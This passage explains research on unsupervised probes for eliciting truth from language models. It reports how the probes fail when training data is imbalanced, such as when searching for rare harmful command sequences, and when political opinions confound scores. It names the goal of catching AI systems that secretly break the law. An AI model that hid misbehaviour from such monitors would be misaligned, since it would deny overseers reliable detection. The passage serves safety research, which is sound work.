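Unsupervised probes can also do poorly when nearly all the training examples belong to one class, as they would in a search for rare misbehaviour. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran a harmful file. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75 at ranking harmful sequences above safe ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The probe trained on comparing numbers instead of these sequences scored 0.87 with Llama-3.1-70B but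 only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. The effect was less predictable on maths, where training only on correct solutions hurt the CCS and PCA probes but training only on incorrect ones didn't.

The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score the maths solutions confidently as true or false and give the opinions scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured what share of the total variation in scores came from the maths solutions. This share is 100% if correct solutions score 3, incorrect ones −3 and all opinions 0, and 50% if the opinions also split between 3 and −3. No method without gold labels for the task itself got above 60%, even though some separated right from wrong solutions well. Some probes mostly learned to tell maths from politics. Canavan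 and colleagues add in their summary, *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, that bootstrapping classified every politically liberal answer as correct.

Two remedies helped in some cases but not dependably. One combined 128 or 256 probes in a weighted vote, in the hope that at least some of them tracked the truth. The other used gold labels from the easy number task, either in the loss or to weight the probes. On LIAR, only the vote among PCA probes avoided following political leaning, but it failed on the news comments. It was also less accurate on the maths solutions in the mixed set when the easy labels set its weights.

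Even in these results, the unsupervised probes had some help, because Canavan and colleagues, like Burns and colleagues, used gold labels to decide which of a probe's two answers meant "true". They also left out methods that fine-tune the model, and they describe some of their datasets, such as the mixture of maths and politics, as unrealistic.

Researchers found all these failures because they had gold labels for the test data, which the developers who most need unsupervised labels don't have. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A method could do well on standard maths benchmarks, then label the real cases by some other salient feature and still get equally good consistency scores. They warn that the flaw "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically". They recommend testing new methods on datasets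 that have gold labels and the same difficulties as the intended use, though real tasks may have difficulties that nobody thought to include.
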